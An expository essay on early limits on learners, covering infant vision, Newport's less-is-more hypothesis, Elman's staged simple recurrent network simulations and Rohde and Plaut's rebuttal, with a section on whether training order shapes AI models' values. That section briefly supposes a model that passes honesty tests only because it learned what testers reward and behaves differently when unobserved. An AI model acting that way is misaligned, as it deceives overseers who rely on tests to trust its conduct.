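# Starting Small: Early Limits on Learners in Children, Robots and AI Training

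## What it means to limit a learner early

Starting small means beginning to learn with restricted abilities or simplified input and getting the full version later. Human infants learn to see this way. A newborn sees coarse shapes and little colour, and sharp vision arrives over the first few years. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* (Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr, 2023) describes the newborn's input as blurry and low-contrast. By contrast, an image-recognition network, a program that learns to name the objects in photographs, is usually trained on sharp colour pictures throughout. *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha, 2025) sets out the hypothesis that infants benefit from poor early input because it helps them build ways of seeing that hold up better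 later in life. Researchers have made similar proposals about children's short memories and about robots that begin with few movable joints. AI systems also learn in stages, which raises the questions of whether early limits could help them too and whether the order in which a system gains its abilities and its values affects the values it ends up with.

### Learner, data and task

An *early limit* restricts the learner itself (its memory, the sharpness of its senses, the joints it can move, or its size) and eases as learning proceeds. *Curriculum Learning*, a survey by Soviany, Ionescu and colleagues (2021), describes, for example, networks that gain computing units during training. A *curriculum* leaves the learner unchanged and orders the material, usually from easy to hard. In other cases, the task or the learner's surroundings change.

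Researchers also call a planned series of tasks a curriculum. *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether the task has changed. If the right answer to each example stays the same throughout training, the trainer has only reordered the data. The task has changed if, for example, a program first learns to mark sentences as positive or negative and then has to name the particular emotion, because the same sentence now has a different right answer.

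A learner's surroundings can change without anybody planning it. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (Smith and Slone, 2017) reviews recordings from head cameras worn by infants. Infants under three months had a face in view for more than 15 minutes of every hour. Near the first birthday, faces were in view for only about 6 minutes an hour, and other people's hands, mostly holding something, had become the common sight. This shift came from the infants' new motor skills and interests and from their parents' behaviour. A change in a child's body can therefore change the order of the data the child learns from, so the categories overlap.

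A limit on the learner and a curriculum can have the same effect. Take the sentence "The dogs that the boy feeds bark." To work out why the last word is "bark" and not "barks", a learner has to connect it with "dogs", five words back. A teacher can postpone this difficulty by presenting "The boy feeds dogs" first. Alternatively, the teacher can present the long sentence right away to a beginner whose memory empties every three or four words. That beginner cannot link "dogs" to "bark" but can still use a fragment like "the boy feeds", which gives the same lesson about singular subjects as the short sentence. In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) tried both methods in simulations and called the part of the input that the learner can use the "effective data".

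Limiting a learner's memory is not quite the same as giving it gradually harder sentences. The forgetful learner also meets fragments such as "boy feeds bark", which are noise, and it takes longer to start making progress. A short memory may also force the learner to cut speech into pieces small enough to store and recombine, which no ordering of sentences does. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025), a study of language models that learn from child-sized amounts of text, treats this as a separate hypothesis from the one about gradually harder input.

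Blur can also be either a limit on the learner or a change to the data. In an infant, it is a limit of the eyes and nervous system. In a computer experiment, the researcher usually blurs the pictures and leaves the network alone, which is formally a change to the data. Toborek and colleagues warn that when a curriculum alters examples instead of reordering them, the benefit may come from the altered examples themselves and not from their coming first. A fair comparison therefore needs a second learner that also gets the altered examples.

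These distinctions determine what a result is evidence for. Toborek and colleagues sorted 107 curriculum strategies from 90 papers on language processing and found that the strategies differed in how they defined difficulty, whether they kept easy examples after introducing hard ones, and sometimes what the curriculum was for. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) adds that recent attempts to revive Elman's idea in modern language models tested the ordering of examples but not memory limits, and found no consistent benefit. Those failures are evidence against curricula, but they are evidence against early limits only to the extent that the two have the same effect.

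### How a network learns

A neural network consists of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Before training the weights are random, and so are the answers. Training then repeats one cycle a great many times. The network produces a prediction for an example, the training program measures the error (the gap between the prediction and the right answer), and it shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure is *gradient descent*:

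$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

where $w$ stands for all the weights together, $L(w)$ for the error they produce, $\nabla L$ for the direction in which that error rises fastest, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

Elman pictures training as movement across a landscape, where each point is one setting of the network's weights and the height is the error. Training begins at a random point and moves downhill. It can end in a *local minimum*, a hollow from which every small step leads up, even though a deeper valley lies elsewhere. Gradient descent allows only small steps from the current weights, whereas a scientist can drop one theory and jump to a quite different one. The network also doesn't keep its old examples, which survive only in the changes they have already made to the weights. Where training goes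 first can therefore matter a good deal.

The main theoretical argument for starting small is an analogy. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) compared easy-to-hard training to a *continuation method*, which finds the low ground in a smoothed version of the error landscape and then gradually restores the original bumps. Soviany and colleagues extend the comparison to smaller networks and easier tasks, which should smooth the early landscape much as easy data do. Limits, curricula and task changes would then be roughly equivalent. The argument works only if the low ground in the smoothed landscape lies near the deepest valley of the real one, which isn't guaranteed for an arbitrary problem.

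The goal of training is *generalization*, meaning right answers on new examples, rather than a low error on the training examples. Elman illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle. The strings 101101, 000000 and 001100 belong to class 1, and 010110, 111011 and 000111 belong to class 0. The task is to classify 011101. If class 1 consists of strings that read the same in both directions, the new string belongs to class 0. If it consists of strings with an even number of ones, or strings whose fifth digit is 0, the new string belongs to class 1. All three rules fit all six examples, so a low training error doesn't show which one is right.

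### Language models and their stages of training

A network that processes sentences needs memory because words arrive in sequence. Elman used a *simple recurrent network*, which reads one word at a time and takes its previous internal state as an extra input. It learned by predicting the next word. The feedback serves as the network's memory, and an experimenter can limit the network early in training by wiping that memory every few words.

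Today's language models learn by much the same exercise, but most use a different design, the transformer, which computes each prediction directly from a stretch of preceding text called the *context window*. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) likens the window to human working memory, because a model in use does not change its weights and can respond only to what the window holds. The comparison is imperfect because a person's memory of a sentence fades within seconds, while a standard transformer can draw on any token in the window, however far back.

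Developers train these models in stages. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of general text and acquires most of its language and knowledge. *Midtraining* is the final part of pretraining, on data the developers have selected. *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant, typically through example conversations and rewards for good answers. Developers do much of the deliberate shaping of a model's conduct in post-training, after it has acquired most of its knowledge. Teaching values first would reverse the usual order.

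### What a model's values are

A model's *values* are the priorities it shows in its choices, including in situations unlike its training. This definition makes no claim about feelings. It is based on choices because stated values are an unreliable guide, and priorities become visible when someone has to give up one legitimate goal for another. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) takes this reasoning from psychology.

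Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, built a measurement on forced choices. They compiled 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, with "A" and "B" as the only permitted answers. They also asked each question with the options swapped, to cancel out any effect of position. They then fitted an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$ to each outcome $x$. The chance that the model picks $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap $d$ between the two averages, measured against their combined spread $s$:

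$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

Here $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the scaled gap into a probability. A model's preferences are coherent if one set of numbers reproduces its choices well. Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples showed circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A).

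Choosing between described outcomes is still close to stating one's values. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) gives a model 3,000 dilemmas in which each action favours some values over others, and ranks 16 values by the model's choices. The values inferred from these choices also predicted risky behaviour on a separate test, so they seem to capture something that holds beyond the dilemmas.

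Measurements of a model's values can depend on the form of the question. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared what 24 models endorsed in the abstract with what they chose in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also accepted "equal" or "it depends". When the dilemmas accepted such answers too, the correlation fell to zero or below for many models, because they mostly declined to choose. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that models show structured priorities that depend on how researchers elicit them. To show that the order of training changed a model's values, researchers will have to ask models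 trained in each order the same questions in the same form, and preferably repeat the comparison in several forms.

### What an early limit could improve

An early limit could make learning faster, raise the final score, or lead to a different solution with the same score. Faster learning alone saves money but produces the same network, whereas a higher score means that training found a better solution. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports an extreme difference in scores, though it tested a curriculum rather than a limit. Its networks trained on the same problems in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), and only the order of the problems differed. Two fixed orders led to 99.5% test accuracy, while ordinary shuffling led to 0.30%. The successful networks had built the structure of the ordering into their solution, so the order was in effect a hint about the answer.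 Ordinary text is unlikely to provide such a clear hint.

A different solution with the same score is harder to notice because the usual test measures only the score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found such cases in medical imaging, language processing and several other fields, as described in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Networks that did equally well on held-back test data behaved very differently under new conditions, even when they differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Changing only the order of examples can also have this effect. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes runs that began with the same weights and differed only in how the examples were grouped into batches. In the two best set-ups, most runs carried their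 skill over to new kinds of image, but one or two runs in five did much worse. Early blur also seems to change the solution. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* reports that networks trained first on blurred pictures end up with filters that gather information from larger areas of the image.

For values, the most important benefit of an early limit is that it could steer training towards one of several solutions that score equally well. Two models can pass the same honesty tests, one because it gives honesty priority and the other because it has learned what testers reward, and they will behave differently where nobody is testing. The score covers only situations that were in the training or the test, but values also apply in other situations. If an early limit could steer training reliably, developers would have control that the score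 alone does not give them. They would still need to work out which order of training leads to the right solution, because knowing that order matters is not enough to choose one.

A lasting effect of this kind requires *path dependence*, where the order of training, not just its content, affects the final learner. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested for it with pairs of identical small networks that learned to recognize handwritten digits. One network learned 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned the two groups in reverse order, and both then had the same final training on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracy differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points, but they classified about 3% of images differently. In a longer run with five pairs, their internal representations still differed after 50,000 updates of shared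 training. Some of this difference may be the ordinary variation between runs that D'Amour and colleagues describe, since reversing the order is itself a disturbance to training.

A *critical period* is a stage of learning in which experience has effects that later experience cannot fully reproduce or undo. For example, children who start learning a language young come to sound like native speakers, while adults who start late usually keep an accent. This is a stronger notion than order mattering, because order can matter even when late training is just as powerful as early training. In that case, later training could undo whatever an early limit did to a model's values.

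Researchers disagree about whether early limits help. The psychologist Elissa Newport's *less-is-more hypothesis* holds that children learn language well because their limited processing lets them take in only small pieces, and Elman drew a similar lesson from his networks. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, replied that networks can learn from the full language from the start. Others attribute the benefit to variety. Vogelsang and colleagues, though sympathetic to the infant's progression from blurred to sharp vision, acknowledge that mixing blurred and sharp pictures throughout training has worked better for recognizing objects than following that order. For AI systems, the dispute is about when to teach values. Some would do so while a model is still weak, perhaps with *staged capability exposure*, which means withholding some abilities, tools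 or knowledge until an earlier stage of training is complete. Others doubt that a model can learn values properly before it understands the world to which they apply.

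## The case that early limits help children and networks learn language

Children are slower than adults at most deliberate learning, yet they usually end up better at languages. Newport proposed the less-is-more hypothesis in 1988 to explain this, and developed it in *Maturational constraints on language learning* (1990). She argued that language learning could get harder with age because memory and reasoning improve, whereas a common view was that a special human capacity for language weakens. On this account, a young child's short-term memory holds little, so the child takes in only pieces of what people say, while an adult takes in longer stretches and stores them whole. A grammar is largely a set of rules for combining pieces, so the child already has the pieces to combine, but the adult has to break the stretches apart first.

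The hypothesis is about how well learners eventually do, and it allows for a slow start. *Developmental changes in brain activation during novel grammar learning in 8-25-year-olds* describes this pattern in second languages, where younger learners start slowly but are more likely to eventually reach native-like skill. In its brain scans, the younger participants showed less activity in areas that handle working memory and syntax. That fits Newport's account but doesn't show that the weaker activity helped anyone learn.

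### Age of first exposure

It is hard to test whether age matters for learning a first language, because nearly all hearing children have one around them from birth. *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* explains that the evidence comes mainly from people whose early years were unusual. Many deaf children, for example, have hearing parents who do not sign, and first meet a sign language when they enter a school for the deaf. Newport compared deaf adults who had begun American Sign Language (ASL) at birth, between the ages of 4 and 6, or after 12. The three groups were about equally good at basic word order. In *morphology*, the way a word or sign combines smaller meaningful parts, people who had signed from birth did best and people who had started after 12 did worst. Lack of practice could not explain these differences, because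 everyone in the study had used ASL daily for at least 30 years.

For Newport's purposes, the kinds of error were more informative than the totals. Elman recounts that late learners tended to use fixed forms in contexts where the inner parts of those forms were wrong. Young native learners who made about as many errors more often left parts out. A child who can leave a part out has presumably begun to treat it as separate from the rest, while a learner who uses a fixed form in the wrong context seems to have stored it whole and never separated its parts.

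Jacqueline Johnson and Newport (1989) found a similar decline in second-language learning. They asked 46 native speakers of Korean or Chinese, who moved to the United States between the ages of 3 and 39, to judge whether spoken English sentences were grammatical. People who arrived by the age of 7 did as well as native speakers. Scores then fell steadily with age of arrival until the mid-teens. Among people who arrived later, scores were low on average, varied widely and did not depend on age of arrival.

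This levelling-off fits the less-is-more hypothesis, because memory also stops growing around that time. But when other researchers gave the same test to 61 native speakers of Spanish, scores kept falling with age even among those who had started English as adults, and a few late learners did about as well as native speakers. Growth in memory can hardly explain a decline between the ages of 25 and 45. *The Effects of Cognitive Fatigue and Articulatory Suppression on Statistical Language Learning* describes a continuing dispute over whether there is a sharp break. It also lists other possible reasons for children's advantage: a more adaptable brain, more years of exposure, a stronger wish to sound like their peers, and less interference from a well-learned first language.

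Late learners of a first language also differ from late learners of a second, which is hard to explain by memory alone. Mayberry (1993), in *First-Language Acquisition After Childhood Differs From Second-Language Acquisition*, tested 36 deaf adults on their recall of long and complex ASL sentences. Twenty-seven had been deaf from birth and had learned ASL as their first language, starting at ages from infancy to late childhood. The other nine had grown up speaking English and learned ASL after losing their hearing in late childhood. These nine did better than people who had started ASL at the same age without an earlier language. Since their starting ages matched, the size of their memories is unlikely to explain the gap. Mayberry (2010) adds that learning a first language late also harms reading and the learning of further languages.

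A defender of less-is-more could reply that the nine had learned English while their memories were small, and that this taught them how to take words apart. That may be true, but the people in Newport's late group had adult memories when they started and had also spent years without a language they could fully use. The sign-language evidence shows that early exposure matters a great deal, but it does not separate these two causes.

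Children can also end up with a more regular grammar than the people they learn from. Newport (2016), in *Statistical language learning*, describes Simon, a deaf child whose parents had learned ASL late and were his only source of it. His situation is not rare, since only 5–10% of deaf signers are native users. Simon's parents produced certain parts of ASL verbs correctly about 70–75% of the time and made inconsistent errors the rest of the time, but Simon got the same parts right almost 90% of the time.

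Newport calls this *regularization*, and young children also do it when learning made-up languages in the laboratory. One explanation is that children have innate principles of grammar that override what they hear. Newport prefers the explanation that limited processing makes consistent patterns easier to learn than inconsistent ones, partly because her group saw similar results with patterns that had nothing to do with language. Other psychologists attribute regularization to weak cognitive control, because a child who cannot easily hold back the most common form produces it nearly every time. That would also be a benefit of immaturity, but it would come from a limit on what children can suppress when they speak, while Newport's original hypothesis concerned a limit on what they take in.

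### Counting forms and meanings

Newport's explanation of why a small memory should help rests on a count. Suppose a sign has three parts, such as the shape of the hand, the path it follows and the manner in which it moves. Suppose its meaning also has three parts: the kind of object, its direction and its way of moving. A beginner does not know which part of the sign goes with which part of the meaning, or whether a meaning belongs to one part alone or to several together. Three parts allow seven selections: three single parts, three pairs and the complete set. The same goes for the meaning, so the number of possible pairings is

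$$(2^3-1)\times(2^3-1) = 7 \times 7 = 49.$$

If the form and the meaning each have three parts, a learner who can hold only one part of each at a time has $3 \times 3 = 9$ pairings to choose from, and three of these are correct. The advantage grows quickly with the number of parts. With five parts on each side, a learner without this limit has $31 \times 31 = 961$ pairings to choose from, compared with 25 for the limited learner.

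Each time the restricted learner sees a sign, it considers only one pairing, which may be wrong, such as handshape with direction of travel. Over many signs, the correct pairings recur more consistently than the wrong ones. If a certain handshape always stands for a vehicle, it will appear whenever someone signs about a vehicle, whichever way the vehicle is going.

Goldowsky and Newport (1993) turned this argument into a simulation. Their learner was a simple program that received forms paired with meanings. It counted how often each part or combination of parts in the form occurred with each part or combination of parts in the meaning. To imitate a child's memory, they added a filter that randomly removed some of the parts before the program counted. Without the filter, the tally included many pairings between larger combinations, such as whole words with whole meanings. With the filter,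 the pairings of one form part with one meaning part stood out more.

For example, suppose the filter keeps each part with a probability of one half. A pairing between one form part and one meaning part survives only if both parts do, which happens a quarter of the time. The pairing of the whole word with the whole meaning needs all six parts, which happens once in 64 times. The simple pairing therefore survives 16 times as often as the whole-word pairing. The filter also removes three quarters of the evidence for the simple pairing, so the learner needs more examples, which is consistent with children's slow start.

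However, the filter adds no information, because the nine simple pairings are already among the adult's 49. An adult who tried simple pairings first, or who noticed which pairings recur across many different words, could find the correct three without forgetting anything. The argument depends on adults failing to do so. Newport had a reason to expect this failure, since the parts of a word that stand out to the eye or ear are often its meaningful parts, and she suggested that adults pay less attention to such cues because they can rely on working things out. A one-part memory would also miss any meaning that two parts carry only in combination, so the limit has to lift eventually for the learner to master the whole language.

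### A network that failed on the full language

Elman reached a similar conclusion while testing whether a simple recurrent network could handle sentences with other clauses nested inside them. Several well-known arguments suggested that it could not. E. Mark Gold (1967) had proved that, for broad families of languages, a learner who receives only correct sentences cannot be sure of settling on the right grammar. George Miller and Noam Chomsky (1963) had argued that nobody could learn a language from statistics alone. They pointed to sentences in which many words separate a plural noun like "people" from its verb "are". A learner who only recorded which words occur together would have to encounter that noun and verb with every possible string of words between them, and there are far more such strings than seconds in a lifetime.

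The two standard explanations of how children learn grammar were that they know part of it innately and that they notice when an expected form never occurs. Elman accepted both as partly true and proposed a third factor, that children themselves change while they learn.

His artificial language reproduced the troublesome features of English on a small scale. Verbs agreed with their subjects, so that boys "chase" but a boy "chases". Some verbs required an object, some allowed one and some could not take one. Sentences could contain relative clauses, which could contain more relative clauses, as in "dogs see boys who cats who mary feeds chase".

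The network had 26 input units, and each word activated just one of them. This code did not show that "dogs" was a noun, plural or related to "dog". Most of the processing took place in a layer of 70 hidden units, so called because they lie between the input and the output. Another 70 units, the context units, held the copy of the network's previous internal state, which served as its memory as it predicted each next word.

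Elman first trained the network on the full language, and it failed to master even the training sentences. Oddly, it might produce "boys who the girl chase see the dog", matching "see" to the distant "boys" but failing to match "chase" to the adjacent "girl". The network also failed when he tried different starting weights, network designs and learning settings.

Elman concluded that early restrictions may be necessary for learning some complex subjects, which is a much stronger claim than that they help. The claim depends entirely on his network's failure to learn from the full language. He published no score for that failure, so the size of the later improvement is unclear. The failure also proved hard to reproduce, since Rohde and Plaut later found that similar networks could learn from the full language.

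### Two ways of starting small

*Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned* uses "starting small" only for limits on the input and "less is more" for limits inside the learner. Elman ran one simulation of each kind, both in five phases.

In the first, he started the network on 10,000 simple sentences (ones without relative clauses), which it went through five times. He then replaced them with a new set that included some complex sentences, and he raised the share of complex sentences with each phase.

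Elman did not think this was how children learn. Adults adjust their speech to children to some extent, but it isn't clear that they simplify its grammar, and children hear every kind of sentence from the beginning. Children's memory and attention span, however, grow over time. In the second simulation, he therefore gave the network the full language throughout and restricted its memory. At first, he set all the context units to 0.5, the middle of their range, after every third or fourth word, which erased what they held about earlier words. He lengthened the interval with each phase and stopped resetting the units in the last one.

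| Phase | Staged input: simple / complex sentences | Staged memory: words between erasures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 / 0 | 3–4 |
| 2 | 7,500 / 2,500 | 4–5 |
| 3 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 5–6 |
| 4 | 2,500 / 7,500 | 6–7 |
| 5 | 0 / 10,000 | no erasure |

Scoring the network takes some care, because even a perfect speaker of the language cannot know the next word. After "boys", the sentence might continue with "who" or with any of several plural verbs. Elman therefore compared the network's output with the probability of each possible next word, as estimated from the sentences themselves. Both are lists of numbers, and one can treat each list as an arrow, $p$ for the network's predictions and $q$ for the estimated probabilities. The cosine of the angle between the two arrows measures how well they agree:

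$$\cos\theta = \frac{p \cdot q}{\lVert p \rVert \, \lVert q \rVert}$$

With staged input, the network's mean cosine at the end of training was 0.852 (1 is a perfect match), and its error was 0.177 (0 is perfect). The network also did well on new sentences that tested a range of grammatical structures.

With staged memory, the network needed 12 passes through the sentences in the first phase, compared with five with staged input. Each later phase again took five, so training took 32 passes in total rather than 25. Elman reports no separate figures for the outcome but describes it as just as good, on both training sentences and new ones. This simulation matches Newport's hypothesis more closely because only the learner changed, not the difficulty of the sentences.

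### Why the short window helped

Sentences in Elman's language varied in a few ways. Words differed in grammatical category and in number (singular or plural), verbs differed in whether they took an object, and clauses differed in how deeply they were nested. These factors interact, and nesting makes the others hard to see. In the example about dogs, boys and cats, the verb "chase" is plural because of "cats", four words earlier, and its object is "boys", which comes even earlier. A learner who has not yet discovered that nouns and verbs agree will find little evidence of this in such a sentence.

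If the memory is erased after every third word, the same sentence arrives in three fragments: "dogs see boys", "who cats who" and "mary feeds chase". The first is a complete simple sentence with a plural subject and a plural verb. The third begins with a singular subject and its verb. The connection between "cats" and "chase" is lost because the memory is erased between them. The useful material that remains mostly has nouns and verbs close together, and it contains every kind of variation except nesting.

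Elman describes learning from the full language as a Catch-22. The network can't discover nouns, verbs and agreement because complicated sentences obscure them, and it can't make sense of complicated sentences until it can represent nouns, verbs and agreement. The early limit solves this by letting the network learn the basic categories first, which then constrain later learning. The error landscape for the full language has many local minima where training can get stuck, but a network that already separates nouns from verbs and singular from plural has only a small region left to search.

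Elman supported this explanation by examining the hidden units. Their 70 values at any moment define a point in a 70-dimensional space, and he used a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the directions in which the points varied most. In a network that had learned successfully, these directions had recognizable meanings, such as the difference between nouns and verbs. Position along one direction showed whether the main subject was singular or plural, even while the network was processing a relative clause. Each further level of nesting shifted the sequence of points in a consistent direction. In a network that had failed on the full language, the points were more scattered and the distinctions were blurred.

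These pictures show that the successful network had organized its knowledge better, but they don't establish that it had to learn the basic categories first. A network that learned the full language by some other method might end up with the same arrangement. A direct test would check when each category appeared in training, and whether the networks that formed the categories earliest were also the ones that succeeded.

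If the explanation is right, it changes what a critical period for language might be. Elman (1991), in *Incremental Learning, or The Importance of Starting Small*, suggested that childhood may be special because adult abilities have not yet developed, rather than because children have a gift that vanishes at puberty. He also offered this as another reason why humans might have evolved a long childhood despite its dangers. The usual explanation is that babies are born before their brains have finished growing, as a compromise between large brains and the narrow pelvis that upright walking favours. Elman did not dispute this, but proposed that slow development also has its own benefit.

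### Why early learning is hard to undo

The mechanism works only if the network keeps what it learns early. Elman derived this from four properties of networks that learn by gradient descent. Small samples are ambiguous, the network loses past examples, and each learning step is small. The network also learns most readily at the beginning and becomes more rigid as training continues.

The rigidity follows from the way training adjusts each weight. The change in the weight from a sending unit $j$ to a receiving unit $i$ is

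$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, \delta_i \, a_j, \qquad \delta_i = f'(\text{net}_i)\times \text{error}_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a_j$ is the activity of the sending unit and $\text{net}_i$ is the total input to the receiving unit. The function $f$ turns that input into an activity between 0 and 1. Its graph is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, and $f'$ is its slope.

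Before training, the weights are small and random, so the inputs to a unit largely cancel out and its activity is close to 0.5, where the slope is at its maximum of 0.25. Training makes the weights larger and pushes activities towards 0 or 1. At an activity of 0.99, the slope is only about 0.01. Suppose the correct activity for an output unit is 0. If its activity is 0.5, $\delta$ has a size of $0.25 \times 0.5$, or 0.125. If its activity is 0.99, $\delta$ has a size of about 0.01. The unit therefore changes less than a tenth as much at 0.99 as at 0.5, although its error is nearly twice as large. This rigidity is a by-product of learning and doesn't require a separate ageing process.

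The network changes most easily at the start of training, when it has seen the fewest examples and is most likely to settle on a wrong rule. Later, that rule is hard to correct. In Elman's view, an early limit helps by ensuring that the first examples are the ones from which the right categories are easiest to learn.

He also noted that noisy early data could help, by keeping the network from settling on a rule before it has seen enough examples to find a good one. An immature nervous system could provide either benefit, since it both filters and distorts what reaches it. This makes the theory flexible, perhaps too flexible. If an early limit can help by either clarifying or corrupting the first data, then finding that it helped doesn't show which mechanism was at work, and a further experiment is needed to tell them apart.

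Elman limited his argument to networks of the kind he used, and some of it depends on details that have since changed. He pointed out that a different measure of error, cross-entropy, removes the activation function's slope from the calculation for output units, though not for hidden ones. Developers now train language models with cross-entropy, and the hidden units in these models mostly have activation functions that do not flatten at both ends. This source of rigidity should therefore be weaker in modern systems, although they may become rigid for other reasons.

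### When a small start teaches the wrong rule

Elman himself described a case in which starting small fails. The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Ordinary OR gives 1 if at least one of the inputs is 1. The two functions agree in three cases out of four:

| Inputs | XOR | OR |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
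| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the trainer withholds the last case until late in training, the network typically learns OR, which fits everything it has seen. It then cannot adjust when the last case arrives, which may be due to the rigidity described above. In a network that has learned OR, each active input pushes the output towards 1, so two active inputs push it far into the flat part of the curve. There, the error is as large as it can be, but the slope is close to zero.

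Catherine Harris (1991) found the same thing with parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. XOR is the two-digit version of this task. Networks learned parity best when they had all the examples from the start. Elman calls this the need to "start big", and he devotes half of his paper to reconciling it with his own result.

Elman had already argued in the 1991 paper that learning in stages can help only if the environment has some structure and the early material contains the main generalizations in a simpler form. A random collection of facts fails the first condition, so any small sample of it will suggest patterns that do not hold for the rest. XOR has structure but fails the second condition, because the three early cases support a simpler rule that is wrong. Simple sentences satisfy both, since nouns agree with verbs in "boys chase dogs" just as they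 do in a sentence with three relative clauses.

These conditions make the case for early limits much narrower than "less is more" suggests. A learner with a short memory can use only short pieces of material, which may not follow the same rules as long ones. Elman conjectured that in language, the short pieces happen to contain the evidence a child needs. To rely on the same effect elsewhere, a trainer would have to know in advance which early examples lead to the right rule, and that requires knowing a good deal about the rule.

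## The case for full capacity from the start

In 1997, Rohde and Plaut tried to reproduce Elman's failure to train a network on the full language from the start, using similar networks and more English-like languages. Their networks did learn this way, and generally learned better than networks that began with simple sentences.

Their explanation is that training already starts small, because a network that learns by gradient descent picks up short, simple patterns before long, complicated ones, even when the examples are mixed together. Holding back the hard examples therefore helps little and gives the network less practice with them. Later work on deep networks, which have many layers of units, found a similar tendency, now called *simplicity bias*.

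### Six languages and 240 networks

Rohde and Plaut kept Elman's basic sentence structure and added rules about meaning. In Elman's language, verbs of the same type and number were interchangeable. In theirs, anyone could walk, but only humans could walk something else, and only dogs could be walked. In five versions of the language, these rules always applied within the main clause, and 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of relative clauses also had to make sense for the noun they described. A sixth version, much like Elman's language, required agreement in number but had no rules about meaning.

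They trained networks on each language in two ways. With full input, a network made 25 passes through 10,000 sentences, 75% of which were complex. With staged input, it made five passes through each of three sets with 0%, 25% and 50% complex sentences, then ten passes through the 75% set. Both kinds of training ended with one more pass at a lower learning rate. They trained 20 networks for each combination of language and training method, for a total of 240 runs.

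Because they had given every construction a probability, they could calculate the correct probability of each possible next word. They scored the networks by *divergence*, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct ones:

$$D = \sum_j t_j \log\frac{t_j}{a_j}$$

Here $t_j$ is the correct probability of word $j$ and $a_j$ is the network's. A perfect network scores 0, and an untrained one scored about 2.6. After training on full input, the average score was 0.024 for the language without rules about meaning, 0.068 when those rules applied only within clauses and 0.092 for the most English-like language. Full input produced better results overall, and staged input did not do better in any of the six languages. Full input had a larger advantage when all relative clauses had to fit their nouns than when none did.

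Staged training could have taught long-distance agreement better even though it did worse on average, so they added up the probability that the networks gave to words that could not legally come next. From the fifth to the fourteenth word of a sentence, where embedded clauses usually fall, the networks trained on full input gave these words less probability. These networks were still far from perfect on the hardest material, and did considerably worse on sentences with three or four clauses, which were rare in training.

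The averages cover only the best 16 of the 20 runs in each condition, so they don't show how often training went badly wrong, which is what Elman had reported. Still, 16 successful runs are enough to show that a small start isn't necessary. The staged networks also saw complex sentences less often, about 120,000 times against 195,000 with full input. Since three quarters of the test sentences were complex, part of the difference may come from less practice and not from the order of training. This lost practice is still a disadvantage of staging whenever training time is fixed.

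### The one case where staging won

Rohde and Plaut then looked for conditions in which starting small should help. They made a language with no links between main and relative clauses, not even agreement in number. They also tried final training sets that consisted entirely of complex sentences. The table gives the mean divergence, where lower is better.

| Links between main and relative clauses | Complex sentences in final set | Full input | Staged input |
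|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| Number only | 100% | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| Number and meaning | 100% | 0.112 | 0.120 |
| None | 100% | 0.105 | 0.064 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. In that language, a relative clause contains no information about the noun before it, so the network has to retain the noun across several words to predict the main verb. With full input, the training data also contains no short sentences in which the noun and verb are close together.

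The staged networks in that condition began with simple sentences that the other networks never saw, so the result may show the value of having easy examples rather than of having them first. The top row of the table comes close to separating these explanations, because simple sentences made up a quarter of the full input there and staging gave no benefit. The networks seem to have used the easy sentences just as well when they were mixed with hard ones.

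### Why Elman's network failed

Differences in settings might explain why Rohde and Plaut's results conflicted with Elman's. Elman used a learning rate of 0.1 and starting weights within 0.001 of zero. After a wide search, Rohde and Plaut had settled on a learning rate of 0.004, starting weights between −1 and 1, and a different measure of error. When they trained networks with settings close to Elman's on a closely matched language, full input still led to a lower squared error than staged input (0.088 against 0.107). Both errors were far higher than the 0.0042 that networks with the better settings had reached. The experiment therefore reproduced the poor learning from full input that Elman had seen, but not the improvement he had seen with staged input.

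The size of the starting weights matters a lot in this network because a word has to pass through a layer of ten units before it reaches the 70 hidden units. If all weights start within 0.001 of zero, replacing one word with another changes a hidden unit's activity by about a millionth at most. The hidden units therefore barely respond to the current word at first, and respond even less to earlier words. The error signal that should correct them is also tiny, because it passes back through equally small weights.

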